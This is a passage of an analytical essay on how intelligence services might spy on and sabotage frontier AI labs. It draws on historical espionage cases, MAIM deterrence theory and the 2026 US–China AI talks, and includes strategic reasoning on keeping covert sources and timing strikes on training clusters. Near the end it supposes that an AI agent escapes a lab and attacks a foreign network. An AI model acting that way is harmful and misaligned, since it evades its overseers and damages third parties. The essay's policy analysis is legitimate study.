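The spies' prospects are probably better than these figures suggest, because the figures count reports, and many of the reported flaws may never have interested an intelligence service. Outside the Linux kernel, Lbath and colleagues could date only 2 to 3% of the flaws. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool, so the true share found by AI is certainly higher.

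Reporting a flaw does not ensure that it gets fixed, either. The same researchers found that when AI companies and others sent reports in bulk to outside software maintainers, the maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the reported flaws. For coordinated disclosures, the median time from report to fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Pesoli (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the capacity to check flaws, fix them and release the fixes is now scarce because finding candidates has become easy.

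Outsiders have become more likely to find the same secret flaw, though. Within six weeks in the autumn of 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. At RAND's old rate, the chance of even one outsider finding a particular flaw in that time was about 0.4%. This is a single striking case, and reporters would not have written about flaws that only one person found. But Lbath and colleagues note that the maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

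Access also lasts longer when the target is slow to install the fix. Che reports in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* that a week after the PHP flaw became public, the United States had patched over a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4%. If the difference extended to AI labs, an American intelligence agency would keep its access in China longer than a Chinese agency would in the United States. A frontier lab probably patches much faster than the average website in either country.

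People disagree about how this will end. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that attackers would have no zero-days left if defenders eventually found every flaw. That could happen only if flaws are scarce enough to run out. There is no sign of this in the records so far, since the monthly count was still rising in October.

AI also helps a service replace the access it loses. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* notes that spyware vendors such as NSO Group reportedly kept several exploits and switched between them as companies issued patches. If a service has three independent ways into a lab, each with a 50% chance of lasting the year, the chance that at least one survives is 87.5%, about the same as for a single exploit in RAND's data. The service would worry less about losing any one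 of them, and so be less inclined to use it early.

The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to keep a security flaw secret or tell the maker. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the number of flaws found with AI requires changes to that process. A LessWrong post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, raised the possibility that agencies would use their exploits early, before AI made them worthless. But it also suggested that the most valuable exploits may be ones that AI can't find, and that an agency that expects to have its own AI soon may not mind losing old ones. There is no public evidence that any agency has used its exploits early for this reason.

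Patching does not end access that doesn't depend on a software flaw, such as access through a stolen password or an engineer who shares information.

### The CIA's losses in China

Human sources can disappear just as suddenly. The New York Times reported in May 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012, according to two former American officials. In 2010 the agency's information about the inner workings of the Chinese government was the best it had been in years. By the end of that year the CIA was receiving less of it, and early in 2011 its officers realised they were losing sources.

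Investigators disagreed about the cause of the losses. Some suspected a traitor, and others thought China had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence secrets to China and was sentenced to 19 years in prison, but the public case did not establish that he had caused the losses. In 2018 Foreign Policy put the number of deaths at about thirty and reported that the communication system was partly to blame. A traitor and a breach of the system may both have contributed.

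If the sources shared a weak communication system, one breach could have exposed them all. Suppose a service has twenty sources, each with a 90% chance of lasting the year. If they face separate risks, the service should expect to lose two, and the chance of losing all twenty is practically zero. If the only danger is instead a 10% chance that the rival breaks their shared system, the expected loss is still two, but the chance of losing all twenty rises to 10%.

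The agency could not replace these people the way a service replaces an exploit. In July 2023, more than ten years after the losses, CIA director William Burns said the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network in China. A training run would be over long before a service could recruit and test a new source inside the lab.

### How Britain protected Ultra

During the Second World War, Britain repeatedly used Ultra, its intelligence from decoded enemy messages, without losing the source. German forces had enciphered many of these messages on the Enigma machine. In the Mediterranean, Ultra often revealed when supply ships would leave for North Africa and which route they would take. Before attacking, the British usually sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly where the ships' crews would see it, so the enemy could assume the aircraft had found the ships. The airmen generally didn't know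 why they were searching that area.

When fog made this story impossible for one convoy from Naples, the British reportedly sent a radio message congratulating an imaginary agent in the port, in a code they expected the Germans to read. This anecdote is hard to confirm. Another famous story is probably false. Winterbotham's book *The Ultra Secret* claimed that Churchill knew from Ultra that the Germans would bomb Coventry in November 1940, and did not act to save it, to protect the source. Historians who checked the wartime records found that he had not known the target in time.

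The precautions worked well. German investigators examined Enigma's security several times and kept blaming their losses on spies, radar or aircraft. The public learned of Ultra only when Winterbotham's book came out in 1974. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, found it astonishing how little anyone had speculated about Allied codebreaking before then.

Even so, Britain lost part of this access in February 1942, when the German submarine fleet in the Atlantic added a fourth rotor to its Enigma machines. British codebreakers could not read the fleet's messages again until December.

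A cover story needs another believable way of learning the same thing. An aircraft was enough to explain how a convoy had been found. A satellite is the obvious candidate for a training run, but it can only explain how a government found a large data centre, not how it knew that Heron was inside.

### What a strike does to the source behind it

In April 1943 American codebreakers decoded the itinerary of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's main fleet. Four days later the United States used it to send fighters that shot down his aircraft and killed him. To protect the codebreaking, the Americans spread a story that observers on the coast had seen him board, and Japan kept using the code.

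The attack on Yamamoto did not depend on later intelligence because his death was permanent, but a lab can resume a training run after a strike. The government that attacks the cluster will urgently want to know whether the lab had a recent checkpoint and has resumed the run elsewhere. The source that led it to the cluster is the most likely to have this information, but the strike may have exposed that source.

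Suppose the government destroys Heron's cluster at site A on 1 May, when the run has 31 days left. The lab has copied that day's checkpoint to its second site, where it stops other work to free 40,000 chips. That site has an older network, so the remaining work takes a third longer, about 41 days, and Heron finishes around 11 June instead of 1 June. The government has started a conflict and gained ten days, though it may believe it has gained many months if it has lost its source.

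The lab can meanwhile use Bayes' rule on the attacker. Suppose it had thought there was a 30% chance that the rival had a source who knew where Heron was. A rival with such a source would hit the right one of the five data centres 96% of the time, and a rival who was guessing would hit it 20% of the time. After the strike, the chance that there is a source is:

0.3 × 0.96 ÷ (0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 67%

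The lab would presumably check everyone who had known the location, replace every password and move the scheduler. Attacking all five sites would hide which one the government had been looking for, but it would do roughly five times the damage and kill more people.

A strike can end open access too. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, IAEA inspectors had estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. After the attacks, Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. Satellite pictures showed that the bombing had badly damaged the buildings, but it had also made it harder to answer the most important remaining question, which was where the uranium was. In November 2025 the agency reported that it still couldn't verify the uranium's location.

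Covert sabotage may preserve a source for longer if the victim mistakes it for an accident, as Iran's engineers did with Stuxnet for many months. But once someone finds the cause, the victim will look for everything else the attacker might know.

A service with two sources could base a strike on one and keep the other to watch what happens next. For example, the engineer might identify the cluster, and the hidden connection might then show whether a job of the same size starts at the second site. This works only if the investigation after the strike doesn't find both sources.

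Axelrod and Iliev's formula can't capture this dilemma directly, because it assumes that the gain from using a resource doesn't depend on whether the resource survives. But it is easy to adjust the die example. Suppose a strike is worth 6 if the government can see a restart and respond to it, and only 2 if it can't. With a stealth of 0.2, the strike is worth:

0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8

In the same example, leaving alone a source with 90% persistence was worth about 3.1, so a strike that looked like the best possible use of the source would be worth less than continuing to watch.

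## Would such spying make the rivalry steadier or an attack more likely?

Even a government that only watches can alarm its rival, because the rival may find the source and wonder what else it was for. The government may also decide to attack because of what it sees. Supporters of MAIM still think that mutual spying can help keep the peace. Their critics mostly accept that the spying will happen, but doubt that governments will learn enough from it.

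### What MAIM needs from espionage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate every other state. A state that lost control of its superintelligence could endanger everyone, including itself. Rivals who saw either danger coming would sabotage the project, and a state that expected sabotage would have little reason to start.

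But rivals have to notice the danger in advance, so the paper puts espionage on the lowest rung of its escalation ladder. The last column of the table is an inference from the earlier sections.

| Rung | Examples in the paper | What the attacker would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's workplace messages, staff devices and buildings | Whom to watch |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | Which run matters and which machines it uses |
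| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code | The same, and whether checkpoints exist elsewhere |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or power plants | The same, and who else uses the building |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to things unrelated to AI | Little about any one run |

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect information to restrain governments, because a state that can tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service can leave the chatbot's data centre alone. They don't want states to rely on espionage alone for this information, and suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

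Secret sources are hard to use for deterrence. A lab will hold back only if it thinks a rival would notice what it was doing. The rival can show this most convincingly by revealing something secret, but it may then lose its source. The paper proposes that states make their general readiness to sabotage well known. This can deter labs without exposing a source, but a lab that thinks it has a good hiding place may still go ahead.

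### When a report prevents an attack and when it causes one

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, worries about both false alarms and missed breakthroughs. In his example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. In his example of a missed breakthrough, American spies fail to detect a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

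A government's choice depends on which mistake it fears more. Let p be the chance that a project is really dangerous, L the loss from leaving a dangerous project alone, and C the cost of attacking a harmless one. If an attack would work, the government should prefer it when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose two governments each think there is a 15% chance that a rival's project is dangerous. One is anxious and considers a missed threat nine times as bad as a mistaken attack, so it will attack if the chance is above 10%. The other is calmer and considers a missed threat only three times as bad, so it will attack only if the chance is above 25%.

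Each has a source inside the project who raises the alarm 80% of the time if the project is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is harmless. The chance of an alarming report is then about one in five (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.205). An alarming report raises the probability of danger from 15% to 59%, while a reassuring one lowers it to 4%.

| Government | With no source | After an alarming report | After a reassuring report |
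|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | Attacks | Attacks | Waits |
| Calmer | Waits | Attacks | Waits |

Spying cuts the anxious government's chance of attacking from 100% to about 20% and raises the calmer government's from zero to about 20%. In either case, about 41% of the attacks that follow an alarming report would hit a harmless project.

The effect of spying depends on what a government would do without it. At present, neither government seems ready to attack on suspicion alone. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that people regard training a model as normal and launching missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Spying would do more for peace if that changed and governments became ready to attack on suspicion.

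### Does the danger come from MAIM or from the race?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to them and to Arnold that the danger comes from racing to build superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI work.

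The reply is right about the spying. American officials were making claims about DeepSeek's chips without any MAIM agreement, and China would want to know about American training runs anyway. But MAIM could still worsen a danger it did not create. Hendrycks and Khoja say that norms should become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. If that made a mistaken attack half as bad for the attacker, the calmer government above would attack when it put the chance of danger above 14%, instead of 25%. It already puts that chance at 15%, so it would attack even without a source.

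MAIM has a better reply about how much damage a mistake would do, because it recommends starting with small steps. Slowing a harmless training run by a week does far less damage than bombing it. Small steps are also supposed to warn the rival that it is getting too close to the line.

But covert sabotage is a poor way to send that message. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives an attacker cover. Meta's engineers dealt with nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day and might not have noticed one more. A lab could also blame a rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage is enough to discourage investment. That may be true of the decision to start a project, but it doesn't help a government that wants to warn a particular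 rival about a particular run.

Arnold's point about missed breakthroughs has no good answer yet. He argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter as much, as DeepSeek-R1 showed. Governments would also have to follow many labs at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States working on frontier models. He thinks China has the easier job, since American labs are less secure and Chinese labs work closely with their government. If so, the United States would be more likely than China to act on guesswork.

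Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous and propose more transparency. More transparency would help only if the rival agreed to it, and a state that had just found a new algorithm would have a strong reason to refuse.

### Red lines and the time to respond

A nuclear attack is a single event that the victim can recognise. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no such event, so a leading state could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. They also doubt that a rival could see the steps clearly or judge how dangerous the resulting AI would be.

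MAIM's supporters name a red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a red line need not be exact. For example, American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, but no one seems willing to test the threshold.

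This shows that a vague threat can deter, but an attack on a power grid is still an event that someone has to order. A lab could hand its research over to AI gradually, without crossing the line on any particular day. Outsiders would also have trouble seeing the change, so a state would probably need someone inside the lab to learn whether people or AI were setting the research agenda.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, thinks a recursion might be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja present his objection as being that rivals would then have no time to act. They answer that most projections have a recursion lasting months to years, and that states could agree to act at an earlier point if waiting for a recursion turned out to be too late.

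Suppose an intelligence service needs two weeks to notice a change in a lab's scheduler and three to confirm what it means, and its leaders need another four to consult allies and issue a warning. If the recursion takes six months, they have about four months left to act. If it takes two weeks, it ends before the service has confirmed anything. Nobody knows which estimate is right, so the reply succeeds only if the projections are correct. Drawing the line earlier gives leaders more time, but more harmless projects would cross it and cause false alarms.

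Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later put rough numbers on the argument, with China as the worried state. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, and he treats them as largely independent. They suggest that someone can take MAIM seriously and still think it will probably fail.

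### Spying that looks like theft

The ladder puts espionage and the theft of weights on different rungs, but the same access may allow both. Arnold warns that there is "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing secrets to get ahead. A lab that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell whether the intruder wanted the job list or the weights, and will probably prepare for the worse possibility.

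Theft could also calm a rival. Wildeford and Delaney note that China might keep up with the United States by stealing its models, in which case there would be no large gap to fear. Delaney adds that a state confident of catching up has less need to attack, though one with too few chips might fall behind even with a stolen model. The calming effect would last only while the thief had access. A leading lab that kept losing its models would have good reason to improve its security, and the rival would then lose access to both the models and information about the lab.

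### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe. If an American lab became secure enough to keep Chinese intelligence out, it would prevent theft, but China would have to judge the lab's progress from outside. In the earlier calculation, the anxious government waited only because its source was reassuring, so it would attack if it lost that source.

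Hendrycks and colleagues worry about this mainly with physical defences. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation. They recommend a similar understanding not to fortify large data centres, since even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival. Delaney draws the same conclusion about cybersecurity, writing that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want labs to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

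This advice is hard to follow, because a lab can't leave a weakness that only a worried government will use. Criminals and terrorists might find it too, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous models away from them. Stopping at SL4 might keep these groups out for now, but perhaps not once AI makes intrusions cheaper.

The dilemma is less severe for information than for sabotage. A lab could secure its weights as tightly as possible and still tell a rival when its next run starts and how large it will be. The rival could then follow the project but would lose the chance to steal the model. It would also lose some of its ability to damage the run, and MAIM depends on that ability as well as on knowing about the project. A supporter of MAIM could therefore object to strong security even in a lab that published its schedule.

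Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, deliberately makes them hard to understand, and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The calculation above suggests that concealment is the worst part of this strategy, at least against an anxious rival.

Researchers at RAND have since proposed less confrontational alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose discouraging attacks by making the AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In the previous section's example, destroying Heron's cluster gained the attacker only ten days because the lab had a second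 site with a recent checkpoint. An attacker who had known this might not have attacked. Resilience can therefore make attacks less tempting, provided the lab lets its rival know about the backup.

### Could agreed disclosure replace some of the spying?

If each side told the other about its large training runs, neither would need as many spies. But each would want some way to check what the other said.

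*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two on monitoring devices attached to them. Some of this equipment does not exist yet. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

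A protected whistleblower is an employee who can report a violation to inspectors without losing his job or going to prison. He may know exactly what a spy knows, but his own government has agreed in advance that he may pass it on. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will do so is:

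1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The chance that at least one person blows the whistle falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but fear of punishment cuts each person's chance of doing so by 90%. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore keep the group small and frightened. But a small group would struggle to keep tens of thousands of chips running, so whistleblowers should be most likely to expose the largest training runs.

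Inspectors could interview engineers without relying on volunteers. They could choose names from a staff list, question each engineer separately, and compare the answers with the lab's declared training runs. Thirty engineers who don't know what the others were asked would find it much harder to invent a consistent story than one engineer would. The lab would still worry about its trade secrets and about inspectors telling an intelligence service back home which engineers seemed unhappy.

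National intelligence remains useful under an agreement because a country could hide a cluster instead of declaring it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some of this intelligence gathering in their 1972 arms control treaties, in which they promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which mostly meant satellites. They did not promise to tolerate human spies, and both countries kept arresting them. Governments might similarly agree to allow some kinds of observation of AI projects and not others.

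An agreement would also let a government respond to a weak report by requesting an inspection. A mistaken request does far less harm than a mistaken attack, so a request is justified at a much lower probability of danger. If missing a threat were a hundred times as bad as a pointless inspection, the government should request an inspection whenever the probability of danger is above 1%.

MIRI has published a draft treaty along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Abecassis co-wrote. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban some kinds of research. The research ban needs human sources more than the training limit does, because even a small experiment can matter a great deal and a count of chips would not reveal its purpose. The draft allows governments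 to contribute their own intelligence and provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. It acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

Disclosure could plausibly answer three of the five questions from the first section: which run matters, when it runs, and how far along it is. Locations and checkpoints are harder to disclose, because a list of clusters and backup sites is also a list of targets. Iraq had this problem with weapons inspectors in the 1990s.

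### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up a commission called UNSCOM to inspect the country with the IAEA. The inspectors needed intelligence because Iraq was hiding things. In June 1991, acting on American information, they photographed lorries leaving a site with undeclared calutrons, which are large magnetic machines for enriching uranium. The United States also lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane and its crew.

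This cooperation helped the inspectors find and destroy a great deal. But most of the inspectors were on loan from governments, and some came from intelligence services. By 1996 UNSCOM was using equipment supplied by those governments to listen to the Iraqi security forces' radios and learn how they moved documents and materials before an inspection. Those forces also guarded Saddam Hussein, so information about how weapons were hidden often also revealed how to find him.

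In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that for three years American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations, without the commission's knowledge, as cover for equipment that intercepted Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly to obstruct them, and the accusation turned out to be partly true.

By then UNSCOM had already left. It withdrew on 16 December 1998 after reporting that Iraq was not cooperating, and within hours the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The targets included buildings used by Saddam's security forces. The military analyst William Arkin argued in the Post that the inspectors' work had helped the Americans choose them.

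UN weapons inspectors did not return for almost four years. Curveball told German intelligence about the mobile facilities during this gap, when nobody could go and look. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which paid its own inspectors. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not send information back to them.

Distrust remained, and when inspectors asked to interview Iraqi scientists alone in early 2003, many insisted on a tape recorder or a witness. Still, the inspectors could check the intelligence agencies' claims. The United States invaded even though, according to Blix's later account, only three of the sites the agencies had suggested contained anything at all, and none had weapons of mass destruction.

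Blix's one-way rule looks like the most useful part of this history for AI. Governments would give inspectors tips, and the inspectors would report only whether a lab had kept to the rules, without naming its machines or backup sites. But a government that receives only a verdict has to trust the inspectors, and one already thinking about an attack may not.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could do the inspecting. It would examine code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the lab was building a dangerous new model. But both sides would have to trust the system. A state would want to know who had built it, because US intelligence used UNSCOM's weapons inspections to spy on Iraq.

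Iraq also weakens the claim that threats of sabotage will bring transparency. Iraq had lost a war and was under crippling sanctions, yet it obstructed the inspectors for years. China and the United States would be much harder to pressure.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The two governments have started talking about AI, though only in general terms so far. They held their first dialogue during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The next round was planned for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that the White House did not say when the channel would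 open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less enthusiastic that day, describing conversations at a technical level and saying there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. It isn't clear whether he meant the planned November round.

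Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about them or about when the two sides would negotiate them.

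Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that spying allegations connected with Nvidia, whose chief executive had just resigned, did not come up at the meeting. That suggests both governments can keep talking while accusing each other of espionage, as Washington and Moscow did in the Cold War. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

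None of these announcements commits either side to disclose a training run or admit an inspector. The incident channel might still keep a government from mistaking an accident for sabotage. If a run failed for no obvious reason, or an AI agent escaped from a lab and attacked a foreign network, the governments could talk before responding. A call would prove little by itself, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility, but it would give the other side a reason to wait for its engineers' report.

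Each government would have to learn of such incidents from its own companies before it could use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need domestic reporting systems and an agreed threshold for notifying the other. He thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A full account of an escaped agent could reveal to a rival which model was involved, how capable it was and where it had been running.
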